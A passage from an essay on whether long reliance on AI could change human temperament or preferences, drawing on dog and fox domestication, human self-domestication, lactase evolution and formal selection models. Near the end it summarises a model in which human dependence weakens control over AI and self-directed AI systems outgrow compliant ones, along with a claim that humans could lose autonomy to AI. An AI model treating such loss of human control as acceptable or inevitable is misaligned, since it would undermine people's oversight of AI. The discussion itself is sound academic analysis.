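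Researchers also disagree about whether dogs give up sooner because of breeding or upbringing. The psychologist Monique Udell gave 10 pet dogs, 10 shelter dogs and 10 hand-raised wolves a box that could be opened, according to Discover's *Dogs Are Poor Problem-Solvers, And It's Our Fault*. The wolves persisted longer than the pets even when no person was in the room. But an eight-week-old puppy opened the box, which suggests that adult dogs may have learned not to try. An owner who scolds a dog for raiding the kitchen bin teaches it to leave closed containers alone. Experience also affects how much dogs look at people. Labradors raised in kennels look later and for less time than pet Labradors, and dogs trained for agility contests look more than untrained ones.

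Upbringing can't be the whole explanation, because the Austrian wolves and dogs were raised the same way and still differed. Ancestry seems to matter among dogs too. *Wolf-like or dog-like?* compared wolfdogs, a breed with recent wolf ancestry, with German shepherds and Labradors. When the task became unsolvable, the wolfdogs spent more time physically working at it than the other dogs did. Most likely, domestication made dogs less persistent, and each dog's experience then affects how much it looks at people.

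Lower persistence is a change in motivation, so selection seems to have altered more than fear. But lower persistence is not a preference for dependence, since someone who gives up on a crossword after five minutes may not want anyone else to finish it.

### Animals that went wild again

Domestic populations can lose their dependence on people. Dingoes descend from domestic dogs and now live without people. Przewalski's horses, which biologists long regarded as the last wild horses, turn out to descend from the first domesticated ones. However, many animals called feral have never left the human environment. Typical "feral" barn cats still live on food that people provide or prey that people attract, and would die out without it.

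Some traits changed by domestication can revert as soon as an animal's surroundings do, because they are responses to those surroundings. Domestic pigs can breed all year, mostly because food is plentiful, and wild boar do the same when they have enough to eat. Feral pigs return to the wild breeding season. In dogs, the change in breeding is genetic. Wolves breed once a year even in captivity, while female dogs come into season about every eight months wherever they live. A genetic change like this reverts only if selection now favours the old trait, and that takes generations.

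It isn't clear how much domestication shrank animals' brains, though brain size is the trait people most often suspect of being lost for good. Their reasoning is that a protected animal has less need of a large brain, and that its feral descendants inherit the smaller one. In 2019 Lord and colleagues found good evidence of shrinkage, relative to body size, only in pigs. A year later they had doubts about pigs too, because wild boar and domestic pigs have interbred for so long. The tame foxes' brains were no smaller than those of the unselected line.

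*Wolf-like or dog-like?* notes that hand-raised dingoes, like wolves, rarely look at people during tasks they can solve. Either their ancestors lost the habit of looking at people after going wild, or they went wild before dogs had acquired it.

The escapes from the Siberian farm show how hard it is to distinguish dependence from a preference for dependence. Several tame foxes got out for days at a time, and all of them came back. Trut thought they would probably have died in the wild, although ordinary foxes that escape from fur farms can do well there. No one tested whether the tame foxes came back because they were hungry, because they missed people, or because the farm was the only home they knew.

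### What carries over to people and AI

Lord and colleagues restrict their 2025 definition to nonhuman species because humans define the human environment and so can't be more or less adapted to it. An environment that AI systems largely run would be different, and the same test could apply to people there, namely whether the population would sustain itself if the systems disappeared. Like the bees without hollow trees, people could fail that test without any genetic change. It would be enough for hospitals and food suppliers to abandon their other ways of working. This part of the comparison applies to people most easily, and it concerns dependence rather than preferences.

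The comparison with breeding is much weaker. In the fox experiment, a team decided which animals reproduced, and about 19 males in 20 had no offspring. Nobody has that power over people. People do decide which AI systems to copy and which to drop, so the systems are more like the foxes than people are. The commensal route is a better parallel because it needs no breeder, but it still requires some animals to leave more surviving offspring than others. Wolves that ran from human camps went hungry, whereas people who avoid AI would not necessarily have fewer children.

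Humans would also evolve more slowly than the foxes did. Foxes breed at a year old, so the first elite pups were born within about six years. Six human generations take roughly 150 years, and humans would change as much in that time only under selection as harsh as Belyaev's. If people with the favored traits had only 1% more children, a comparable change would take millennia.

The most important point for alignment is what the animals wanted, and the foxes are the strongest evidence that selection can change wants as well as fears. The elite pups sought people out and snarled at one another as they competed for a handler's attention. But the breeders had selected for this interest in people. According to *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, they first removed fearful and aggressive foxes and then chose the friendliest of the rest. So the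 experiment shows that a desire for human company can spread quickly when it determines which animals breed, but not that the desire appears on its own once fear has gone. Apart from pets, most domesticated animals don't form close relationships with people, as Nautilus' *How We Really Tamed the Dog* observes.

Wanting company also differs from wanting to be provided for. Trut writes that the foxes people raised as pets were as devoted as dogs but as independent as cats. On the farm, keepers caged and fed both the tame and the unselected lines, so neither could show whether it would rather find its own food. Researchers could test this by offering both lines the same meal from a puzzle they can solve and from an automatic feeder, with no person in sight, and seeing whether the tame foxes choose the feeder more often.

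## Whether humans domesticated themselves

Some anthropologists think our ancestors became tamer because of how they treated one another, without anyone breeding them as Belyaev bred foxes. They call this self-domestication. If they are right, a social arrangement that nobody designed for the purpose has already changed people's inherited temperament once.

In 1795 the German naturalist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach wrote that humans are "far more domesticated" than other animals. Darwin disagreed, because he took domestication to mean choosing which individuals reproduce, and human "breeding has never long been controlled". The one exception he mentioned was the Prussian king who matched tall soldiers with tall wives (Del Savio and Mameli, 2020, *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution*). Early in the twentieth century, racists and eugenicists claimed that only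 some peoples were domesticated. By 1962 the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky thought the notion of human domestication too vague to be useful.

Current defenders of the self-domestication hypothesis avoid the vagueness by defining self-domestication narrowly. Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, defines both domestication and self-domestication as a fall in a species' tendency towards reactive aggression. Unlike Lord and colleagues' definition, this one doesn't involve dependence, so a species could be thoroughly self-domesticated without depending on anyone.

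### Executed bullies or successful friends

Richard Wrangham, an anthropologist at Harvard, starts from a group like those of most apes and monkeys in which several males live together. One male dominates because he has beaten the others one at a time, and he fathers more offspring than they do, so selection favors a violent temper. Once they have language, weaker males can find out who else wants him dead and agree on when and where to kill him. They attack when he can't fight back, so they run little risk. Over many generations, men who react violently to every challenge leave fewer children, but planned aggression survives because men who can calmly plan a killing are at no disadvantage.

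Wrangham bases this on how mobile hunter-gatherers treat a would-be despot. They typically try ridicule, reprimands and ostracism, and kill him if those fail. Anthropologists have recorded capital punishment in such societies on every inhabited continent. Wrangham thinks the process began about 300,000 years ago, or some 12,000 generations ago.

In *Survival of the Friendliest* (2017), Brian Hare, an anthropologist at Duke University, argues that selection favoured people who were friendly towards their own group. He argues that milder emotional reactions, combined with more self-control, made them tolerant enough to cooperate and learn from one another. Chimpanzees, which lack that tolerance, understand when they need a partner to get food, but they stop cooperating once one of them can easily take the whole reward. Hare also notes that the tame line of Siberian foxes followed human gestures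 better than unselected foxes did, although nobody had bred them for that skill. This suggests that some social skills arise as a by-product of selection for friendliness.

The two accounts predict much the same people but differ about what selected for them. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, reviews nine proposed causes and finds that most can't explain what stops a determined bully. If the other hunters refuse to work with him, he will catch less, but he can take what they catch, as a male lion feeds on prey that females have killed. Only a coalition can prevent this. I think the argument is convincing about how the process would have started, but less so about what happened once bullies were rare. By then, women could choose gentler men more freely, and Wrangham agrees that their choices probably mattered more over time.

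The execution account has its own gaps. Kimbrough, Myers and Robson (2021), in *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication*, ask why a bully wouldn't form his own coalition with a few violent brothers. They also cite work suggesting that as recently as 200,000 years ago people spoke in phrases of at most two words, which would have made it hard to plan a killing together. They propose instead that elders killed the infants of violent fathers, which would have been safer and needed less discussion, though they admit their evidence is largely circumstantial.

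We also don't know how often groups killed their bullies in the distant past, as Wrangham accepts. Among the Ache, a foraging people of Paraguay, only one of the 87 men aged 15 to 54 whose deaths were recorded over eighty years was killed by a member of his own band. Rare killings could still add up over 12,000 generations if the victims were reliably the most aggressive men, but we can't tell from a single death whether they were.

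### Skulls and skeletons

The anatomical evidence is that our species shows all four changes that archaeologists use to recognise domestic animals: a lighter body, a shorter face with smaller teeth, less difference between the sexes, and a smaller braincase. The oldest known skulls of *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old and already have shorter faces, smaller teeth and slighter brow ridges than those of earlier humans. Wrangham adds that living men with narrower faces tend to be less reactively aggressive.

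This is evidence of tameness only if tameness tends to produce such changes, and the domestication syndrome is disputed even in animals. Wrangham concedes that the human traits might be separate adaptations unconnected with aggression. Shilton, Breski and colleagues (2020), in *Human Social Evolution*, mention that foxes bred in Siberia to be more fearful and aggressive also developed white spots and altered stress hormones. If breeding for fear and aggression can produce part of the syndrome, finding part of it in humans is poor evidence that they became calmer.

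Sex differences in body weight are also awkward for the self-domestication hypothesis. Wrangham and Hare use bonobos as their main example of a wild species that domesticated itself, and compare them with chimpanzees. But in figures collected by Shilton and colleagues, male bonobos weigh 1.35 times as much as females, compared with 1.31 times in chimpanzees and 1.16 times in humans. Wrangham instead points to teeth, which differ less between the sexes in bonobos than in chimpanzees.

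The brain evidence is weaker still. Human brains grew through most of the history of our genus and began to shrink only recently. Accounts differ on when and by how much. *One Health, Two Species* gives a loss of 10 to 15% over 30,000 years, Shilton and colleagues give 10% over 10,000 years, and Hare dates the decline to the past 20,000 years. On any of these dates, the shrinkage began more than 250,000 years after self-domestication did in Wrangham's account. The tame foxes' brains didn't shrink, so selection for tameness doesn't necessarily make brains smaller.

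Erin Hecht, a Harvard neuroscientist who has studied the brains of dogs and of the Siberian foxes, uses evidence about brain evolution to evaluate the hypothesis that humans domesticated themselves in *Has domestication shaped the evolution of the human brain* (2025). Hecht also discussed the limits of the "domestication syndrome" idea on the podcast Many Minds in November 2025. Overall brain volume is a crude measure for testing a hypothesis about temperament, since a brain could become less reactive without changing size. The circuits that govern reactive aggression would provide better evidence, but they don't fossilise.

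### How much people fight

According to Wrangham, aggressive conflict within groups is between a hundred and a thousand times rarer among humans than among wild chimpanzees or bonobos. Different ways of counting are unlikely to explain a gap that large. But the gap doesn't show when human aggression fell, or how much of the fall is genetic, since people grow up with rules against hitting each other. If bonobos domesticated themselves, the process still left them fighting within groups at least a hundred times as often as people do, so something else must account for much of the human difference.

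Recent work casts doubt on whether bonobos are especially peaceful. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,243 aggressive acts in 22 zoo groups, nine of chimpanzees and thirteen of bonobos. The study found no overall difference between the species, whether it counted all aggression or only aggression involving physical contact. But female bonobos attacked males more than female chimpanzees did, and male chimpanzees directed relatively more of their aggression at females.

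Field studies conflict. In one comparison, wild male bonobos were about three times as aggressive as wild male chimpanzees, and in another, male chimpanzees were more violent. Zoo animals don't have to compete for food as wild ones do, so the two species may differ in the wild in ways the zoo result doesn't show. Chimpanzees also sometimes kill members of their own group, which nobody has reported in bonobos, so bonobos may still be less dangerous. But the parallel with humans depends on bonobos having both the anatomical traits and the milder temper, and the milder temper now looks uncertain.

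### The BAZ1B study

The best-known genetic evidence comes from a rare condition called Williams-Beuren syndrome. People with it lack one copy of each of 28 neighbouring genes, have distinctive faces, and tend to be unusually friendly. One of these genes, BAZ1B, helps control the activity of other genes in the neural crest, the embryonic cells that help form the face.

Zanella, Vitriolo and colleagues (2019), in *Dosage analysis of the 7q11.23 Williams region*, grew neural crest cells from people with Williams syndrome, people with an extra copy of the same region, and unaffected people. The main set had 11 cell lines. They then reduced the activity of BAZ1B, a gene in the region, by about 40% or 70%. This altered how readily the cells formed and moved, and the activity of 448 other genes rose or fell with the amount of BAZ1B. The team also compared modern human genomes with those of Neanderthals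 and Denisovans, another extinct human group. BAZ1B and the genes it influences had unusually many changes in regulatory DNA that were present in modern humans but not in the extinct groups. They call this the first empirical validation of the self-domestication hypothesis.

The experiments are good evidence that BAZ1B helped to shape the modern face, but they tested cells in a dish, which cannot show how the gene affects behaviour. The evidence linking it to temper comes from people with the syndrome, which also affects 27 other genes. Zanella and colleagues themselves cite a different gene from the same region, GTF2I, for extreme sociability in dogs and foxes. Selection could have favoured the BAZ1B changes for their effect on faces, even if they had no effect on behaviour. In Chiu's news report *基因證據指早期人類曾自我馴化 變得攻擊性較低、合作性增強*, Wrangham thinks many other genes may have been involved and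 warns against reading too much into this one.

Broader genetic evidence comes from *Self-domestication in Homo sapiens* (Theofanopoulou, Gastaldon and colleagues, 2017), which found that the genes selection seems to have favoured in modern humans overlap more than chance would predict with those it favoured in several domestic species. Shilton and colleagues describe the overlap with dogs as 15 genes, four of which have characteristics associated with the domestication syndrome. Many genes affect several traits, so selection may have favoured the same gene in humans and domestic animals for different reasons.

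### The comparison with Neanderthals

Neanderthals are the most useful test of the idea because they were close relatives of modern humans who kept heavy faces and brow ridges. If those features go with a violent temper, Neanderthals should have fought more than modern humans. *Similar cranial trauma prevalence among Neanderthals and Upper Palaeolithic modern humans* (Judith Beier and colleagues, 2018) reported that the two groups had similar rates of skull injury. These modern humans lived well over 200,000 years after self-domestication supposedly began, so a large fall in fighting should have been visible by then.

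The finding doesn't refute Wrangham's version. Falls, hunting accidents, raids and executions also break skulls, and Wrangham expects raids and executions to continue. But if injuries from planned violence can offset any drop in injuries from brawling, skull injuries can't confirm the hypothesis either.

Neanderthals are also a problem for the proposed role of language. McCall (2025) notes in *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition* that their brains were nearly the same size as ours, that they made similar stone tools and symbolic beads, and that many researchers therefore think they could speak. If they could also use language to plot against bullies, their faces should have become less heavily built too. Wrangham predicts that their language was less sophisticated than ours, but researchers still debate this.

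Skulls continued to become less robust long after everyone could talk, so McCall looks instead for a cause that continued until recently and varied between populations, and proposes competition between men for mates. Where some men have several wives, or men marry much later than women, more men compete for each available woman. Among modern hunter-gatherers, McCall finds that population density influences these mating patterns far more than any other factor.

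This would explain differences between populations better than a single invention such as language can. But evidence about ancient population density is sparse, as McCall acknowledges, and Wrangham had already objected that crowding sometimes makes captive primates more aggressive and sometimes has no effect. McCall's account also still assumes that a lighter skull reflects less aggression. It mainly removes the need for executions, by proposing that men could have become milder because their chances of marrying changed.

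### Tameness or self-control

Shilton and colleagues accept that humans evolved to get along but deny that this made them like domestic animals. They think selection favoured the ability to control emotions and use them flexibly. A tame fox is calm when a hand enters its cage because it feels little fear or anger, but a person may feel furious with a colleague and say nothing, then shout at a referee that evening. Men's testosterone shows some of the same flexibility, rising when they compete with outsiders and falling when they compete within their own group.

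On their account, human ancestors first needed this control to communicate by gesture and make music together, and later needed more of it for language. Much of the change would then have begun with *Homo erectus*, long before 300,000 years ago. They compare humans with other highly social mammals, which live in complicated societies and control their emotions. Dogs, by contrast, are worse than wolves at cooperating with their own kind.

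Hare already gives self-control a large role, so this disagreement is partly about what to call the process. Wrangham would reply that self-control doesn't remove a tyrant, since a male who controls his temper well still gains from attacking his rivals. That is a fair point about what drove selection, but self-control seems to describe living people better than tameness does. People can still be violent when they or their group think violence is called for, and the hypothesis depends on this, because somebody had to carry out the executions.

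### What it would show about AI

If Wrangham is right, a way of living together can change inherited temperament without anyone intending it. The conspirators only wanted to get rid of one man, and calmer descendants would have been a side effect. This would support part of premise 2 of the opening argument, which holds that under long reliance on AI, people disposed to accept direction might leave more offspring. It is a better precedent than the foxes because it involves people and needs no breeder.

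It would show this only for reactive aggression, not for docility or a preference for dependence. The mobile hunter-gatherers Wrangham uses as a model are supposed to be the product of 12,000 generations of self-domestication, yet they famously resist being told what to do. They typically have no dominant male, because the rest of the group combines against anyone who tries to become one.

Wrangham's later article connects the hypothesis more closely to obedience. A group that could safely kill its strongest member could kill anyone, including people it considered selfish, troublesome or unlucky, so everyone had a reason to follow its norms. Wrangham compares the resulting cooperativeness to a self-imposed tax that protects people from punishment. Simon also wrote of a tax, but Simon's learners bear it because they can't tell which lessons are bad for them, whereas Wrangham's conformists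 bear it because refusing could get them killed. Either process could make people readier to accept what their society tells them, but Wrangham's depends on a penalty that nobody faces for ignoring a chatbot.

Human self-domestication also differs from animal domestication in who did the selecting. In the domestication of sheep or foxes, the stronger party controlled the weaker one's breeding. In Wrangham's account, the weaker members of a group combined against the strongest, and kept the capacity for planned violence that let them do it again. Writers who compare reliance on AI to domestication usually cast AI as the keeper. The human precedent better fits a case in which users or governments act together to shut down a system that has gained too much control.

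The hypothesis therefore supports premise 2 only modestly. It makes it more believable that unplanned selection could act on human temperament over hundreds of thousands of years, but it provides no example of selection for wanting to be looked after. None of the nine causes that Wrangham reviews involves relying on an adviser.

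## Genetic selection on people who rely on AI

Reliance on AI can change people's genes over generations only if it affects how many children they have or how many of those children survive. Most inventions probably had no measurable genetic effect. Dairy farming did, and it is the standard example of gene-culture coevolution, in which a cultural practice changes which genes spread.

### Milk and the ability to digest it

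Babies break down lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase. Most people make much less of it after weaning, but some have a genetic variant that keeps them producing it for life, a trait called lactase persistence. Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009) note in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* that the variant was very rare or absent among the first farmers of central Europe, and that it would probably have given no advantage without a supply of fresh milk.

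People in Europe used milk before the genetic variant for lactase persistence began to spread. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022) used around 7,000 fat residues from pottery, found at more than 550 sites, to show that milk use was widespread from the time of the first farmers. The variant began to spread about 6,000 years ago, according to *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, which estimates its selection coefficient at 0.0194. This means that people with the variant left roughly 2% more descendants in each generation than people without it.

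Gerbault, Moret and colleagues (2009) test a rival to the farming explanation in *Impact of Selection and Demography on the Diffusion of Lactase Persistence*. The rival explanation is that milk helped people in the far north absorb calcium, because weak sunlight left them short of vitamin D. That may have added to the advantage in Europe, but it can't explain why lactase persistence also evolved in Africa. According to *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele*, the trait evolved separately at least five times, in Africa and the Middle East as well as Europe.

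Estimates conflict on when selection for lactase persistence was strongest. In *Low Prevalence of Lactase Persistence in Bronze Age Europe*, Burger and colleagues report a frequency of only 7.1% at a Bronze Age battlefield in Germany's Tollense valley and estimate a selection coefficient of 6% over the last 3,000 years. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) infer strong selection until about 100 generations ago, or roughly 2,900 years, and weaker selection since. The medieval evidence seems to favour a late rise, since the frequency in Germany had reached 72% by about AD 1200, close to today's level, though migration could account for some of that increase.

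It is also not obvious why the variant helped so much, because milk usually gives adults who can't digest lactose an upset stomach at worst. The pottery study's explanation is famine and disease. According to the University of Bristol's *Famine and disease drove the evolution of lactose tolerance in Europe*, people without the variant who were already malnourished or ill were more likely to die before or during their reproductive years.

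Europeans used milk long before most of them could digest it as adults. The genetic variant that let them digest it probably spread because people without it died younger. Reliance on AI would need a comparable effect on deaths or births to cause genetic selection. The variant changed people's ability to digest milk, but there is no sign that it made them want milk more.

### Selection in the last 10,000 years

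Lactase persistence used to look like one of a few exceptional cases. As of 2024, no study of ancient DNA from Europe and the Near East had found more than 21 places in the genome where selection had clearly acted. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, found 479, using DNA from 15,836 people who lived over the past 18,000 years. For each variant, they tested whether when people lived helped predict how common it was, after accounting for ancestry. A steady trend beyond what ancestry predicts suggests selection rather than migration. The median strength of selection was 0.86%, close to the 1% advantage used earlier to illustrate how slowly genetic selection works.

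The variants with the strongest signals of selection often affect immunity and the blood, but they were no more likely than other variants to affect mental health or behaviour. Because behaviour depends on many variants with tiny effects, Akbari and colleagues also tested polygenic scores, which add up such effects to predict a trait in living people. Over ten thousand years, the average score for intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations and the score for years of schooling by 0.63, while the score for schizophrenia fell by 0.74. At the study's assumed 29 years per generation, the intelligence score rose by about 0.002 standard deviations per generation.

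These figures don't show that ancient people became cleverer. For most of the period, nobody took intelligence tests or went to school, so selection must have acted on something else that the same variants affect. That may have been metabolism, since the variants in these scores overlap heavily with those that protect against type 2 diabetes. A score for schooling can reflect how parents raised their children as well as the children's own genes. Scores based on comparisons within families avoid this problem. They rose too, but the evidence for that rise is much weaker.

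Data from other regions are more limited. Colbran and colleagues tested 7,244 people from five parts of the world and found 31 signals of selection, 24 of them in Europe, where their method works best. Their simulations suggest that even in Europe the method misses about half of the variants with a 2% advantage. If AI gave some disposition a 1% advantage, and the disposition depended on hundreds of variants, this kind of test would almost certainly miss it.

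Selection can also change direction quickly. Akbari and colleagues cite evidence from Iceland that selection lowered the genetic score for years of schooling over the last century, after the score had tended to rise for thousands of years across the wider region. Perhaps people who study for longer now start families later. If so, a modern institution reversed selection on a behavioural trait within a few generations, and AI would need to have a similar effect to change human preferences through selection. But Icelanders also came to spend much longer in school over that century, so social change more than offset the genetic trend.

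### How long a change would take

Geneticists estimate the speed of such changes with the breeder's equation, which is the formula applied earlier to Belyaev's foxes:

response = heritability × selection differential

The response is the change in a trait's average per generation, and heritability is the share of the trait's variation that comes from inherited genetic differences. Since nobody selects who becomes a parent, the selection differential is the difference between the average for everyone and the average for parents, counting each parent once per child.

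Suppose a questionnaire measures how readily people accept direction, its scores have a heritability of 0.4, and the selection differential is 0.05 standard deviations. The average score then rises by 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 standard deviations per generation. A shift of one standard deviation, which would put the average person above 84% of today's population, would take 50 generations, or about 1,450 years.

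A differential of 0.05 requires a large gap in family size. For example, it would arise if the half of the population that accepts direction more readily had 2.13 children on average and the other half had 1.88, a difference of about 13%. If the difference were only 1%, the average would move by about 0.0016 standard deviations per generation, and the same shift would take around 18,000 years. That rate is similar to the long-term rise in the intelligence score, so the 1,450-year figure is based on a change roughly ten times as fast as that rise. The comparison is rough because a polygenic score captures only part of the genetic variation.

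Both estimates assume that selection keeps pushing in the same direction, which it often doesn't. Akbari and colleagues found that a variant which greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis became more common between about 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then less common. AI products change every few months, so a disposition that helps people get the most from one system may be useless with its successor. Selection would also stop if everyone came to rely on AI equally, because it requires differences between people.

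Embryo selection could be much faster. Suppose every couple using IVF had five embryos and picked the one with the highest score for some trait, and the score explained 10% of the trait's variation in the population. The variance in scores is half as large among siblings as in the population, so the chosen embryo would average about 0.26 standard deviations higher on the trait than one picked at random. If all births happened this way, one generation would bring 13 times the change in the example above, but if one birth in a hundred did, the population average would move by only 0.0026 standard deviations. Of the possible routes, this would most resemble the fox farm, because somebody would be choosing which offspring to have. But the choice would favour docility only if parents wanted docile children, and many would probably prefer the opposite.

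### AI as a partner or a parasite

In a 2024 paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?*, Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at UNSW Sydney, tried to predict the genetic effects of everyday AI use. According to Neuroscience News' *How AI Could Shape Human Evolution in Subtle Yet Profound Ways*, the paper compares AI to other species that have affected human evolution, including predators, parasites and competitors, and leaves aside possibilities such as human extinction or enslavement.

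In Live Science's *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*, Brooks describes our relationship with computers as a mutualism, in which each species gives the other something it needs. Computers are "beasts of computational burden" that people maintain in return for their work. But a mutualist can evolve into a parasite, and Brooks thinks social media may have done so. It began as a useful way to stay in touch, then took up so much attention that many users no longer have enough time for sleep or for each other.

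Selection would favour people who take readily to AI if it helps its users to raise more children (mutualism), and people who resist it if it leaves users with fewer (parasitism). Brooks suggests that in the parasitic case, people might evolve to be better at ignoring social media and harder to provoke with posts designed to enrage them.

AI companions are the most obvious way for AI to affect births, and Brooks thinks they are probably already influencing who finds a mate. Suppose the 10% of people most drawn to AI companions had half as many children as everyone else. With a heritability of 0.4, the average attraction to such companions would fall by about 0.037 standard deviations per generation, nearly twice as fast as the change in the earlier example. This goes against the comparison with domestication, because people would be evolving to want AI less. Brooks also considers whether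 people might become warier of anyone they meet through a screen, or feel less lonely without human company and become more solitary.

Brooks doesn't put much weight on any of these predictions. Brooks concludes that AI's effects on genes are likely to be small compared with its immediate effects on people's lives and its effects on culture, and also notes that evolution is hard to predict even for organisms kept under controlled conditions.

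One prediction is that human brains will get smaller. Brooks argues that brains shrank over recent millennia because writing and shared knowledge reduced how much each person had to remember, and that AI could take this further. Smaller heads would make births safer. But estimates of when the shrinkage began range from about 30,000 to about 3,000 years ago. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so it could have started the shrinkage only if the latest dates are right, and few people could read even then. People were sharing knowledge by talking long before writing.

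The genetic evidence doesn't support the idea of recent selection for smaller brains. Akbari and colleagues found no sign of selection on variants associated with brain volume. They could have missed a weak trend, and brains could also have shrunk for reasons unrelated to memory, such as smaller bodies. Smaller heads are probably also less of an advantage in childbirth now that surgeons can deliver a baby whose head is too large.

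### A single evolutionary unit

In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested that selection could come to act on humans and AI together. Their article draws on the theory of major evolutionary transitions, the rare events in which separate living things became parts of a larger one. For instance, the cells of animals and plants descend from two microbes that merged. Similarly, people might supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). AI could then become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual" (quoted in the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, 2025).

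Selection can act on human–AI pairs only if the pairs differ, the differences affect how well they reproduce, and offspring inherit those differences. Children already inherit their parents' genes. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that passing on the AI would only require copying algorithms from the parents' devices to a device for each child. A family whose AI gave unusually good health advice might then raise more children, who would inherit both the family's genes and its AI.

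Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, adds two other routes. AI systems might reproduce by themselves and form partnerships with people, as separate species do. Or a permanent AI infrastructure might change the conditions in which people reproduce, without reproducing itself. Rainey doesn't think the second route would create a new individual, though it would come close if institutions allowed people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system.

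Today's AI mostly fails the requirement for inheritance. When a company updates its chatbot, the change reaches parents, children and strangers at once. Families differ in their saved conversations and settings, but those differences are slight and a new product can erase them. A system that learned from one household for decades and was then passed to the children would come much closer to meeting the requirement. The theory may also not fit people well, even apart from AI. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, which isn't about AI, argues that human societies may have gone through major transitions without becoming evolutionary individuals.

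If a merger did happen, people would probably lose some of their independence. In a 2026 article, Rainey observes that the parts have lost autonomy in every known transition, and that the lineage that begins the process doesn't necessarily end up in charge. When the two ancient microbes merged, one gave rise to the cell's nucleus and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey thinks humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position. Hochberg is less worried, and says such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. But a stable whole isn't necessarily good for its parts. The theory also doesn't predict what people would want, since a part can lose its independence without coming to prefer dependence.

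### Why reliable AI would favour dependence

An appendix to Lo and Zhao's paper models selection on human independence directly. Each person either maintains the ability to live without AI or relies on AI. In normal times, independent people have a fraction c fewer children, because maintaining that ability takes resources. AI fails in any generation with probability p, and when it does, only independent people have children. People inherit a probability f of choosing independence. In a family line with f = 0.1, about a tenth of the members are independent in every generation. A low f is closer to a preference for dependence than tameness is, because f describes what people choose.

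In a normal generation, a line's size is multiplied by 1 − cf, and in a failure by f(1 − c). Because growth compounds over generations, the line that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

p log[f(1 − c)] + (1 − p) log(1 − cf)

A line with f = 0 grows fastest until the first AI failure wipes it out, while a line with f = 1 survives every failure but has fewer children in every generation. Setting the derivative to zero shows that average growth is highest at exactly f = p/c, or at f = 1 if p is greater than c. If independent people have 30% fewer children and AI fails in 3% of generations, the best share of independent people is 10%. A line with that share grows on average about 8% faster per generation than one in which half the people are independent.

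Making AI more reliable lowers p, and the best share of independent people falls in proportion. Lo and Zhao assume that AI could fail in any round of training and deployment, and that there are 25 to 120 such rounds in a human generation. The following table uses 50 rounds and keeps c at 0.3.

| Chance of failure per round | Chance of failure per human generation | Best share of independent people | Size of the next generation after a failure |
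|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 100% | 70% of the previous one |
| 0.2% | 9.5% | 32% | 22% |
| 0.02% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Staying independent of AI protects people when it fails, but it reduces their reproductive success by the same amount in every generation without a failure, however rare failures are. When AI seldom fails, the family lines with the least protection grow fastest, so the rarer failures do far more damage.

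Lo and Zhao assume that people's ability to restrain AI is proportional to the share of people who are independent, so dependence also weakens human control over AI in their model. In one of their examples, AI systems that comply with human wishes outgrow self-directed ones only if more than 40% of people are independent. In the table, a failure rate of 0.2% per round already leaves too few independent people for that to happen.

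The result p/c depends heavily on the assumption that people who rely on AI have no children during a failure. Under a more general formula in the same paper, with p at 0.03 and c at 0.3, the best share of independent people would fall from 10% to zero if reliant people had even 7% of their usual number of children during a failure. Few failures would stop reliant people from having any children, so selection probably protects independence less than p/c implies.

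A 30% reduction in family size from independence is also very large, and a smaller one would favour independence. If the reduction were only 1%, a 1% chance of total AI failure per generation would be enough to make complete independence the best strategy. If relying on AI led people to have fewer children, as AI companions might, independence would have the advantage even if AI never failed.

Even where selection favours some independence, the effect may take a long time to appear. With p at 0.03, a failure happens about once in 33 generations, or roughly every thousand years. Until one happens, selection in the model works only against independence. Over 33 generations without a failure, a line with f = 0.1 would shrink to just over a third of its original size relative to a line that relied completely on AI. Lo and Zhao conclude that keeping control of AI may require institutions that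 maintain more human independence than selection would preserve.

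## Cultural selection for reliance on AI

People can pick up a practice from anyone, at any age, and later drop it, whereas they inherit their genes once, from two parents. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that people very commonly copy others of their own generation and older people other than their parents. People also choose what to copy by looking at results, while mutations arise at random. An office worker who sees a colleague finish a day's work by noon with an AI tool may try it that afternoon. ChatGPT reached its present audience in four years, about a seventh of a human generation, which is too short a time for any gene to spread that far.

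*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) lists values, practices, norms, symbols and tools as parts of culture, and these can spread separately. Suppose one person in an office starts drafting reports with a chatbot and the others adopt it. After some months, they habitually open it before thinking about the report. Later, a norm may form that people shouldn't draft reports themselves because it wastes the employer's time, and this puts pressure even on staff who enjoy writing. The staff's values have changed only if they would rather not write even when they have the time and skill and nobody minds.

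Tools probably spread most easily, because other people can see them and what they produce. People can see a colleague's report without knowing whether the colleague would rather have written it unaided. So we can infer little about people's values from how many of them use a tool.

### Complement and substitute

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models how two ways of using AI would compete. Someone with an essay to write, for example, can use AI as a complement, by asking it for suggestions but writing the essay themselves, or as a substitute, by having it write the essay.

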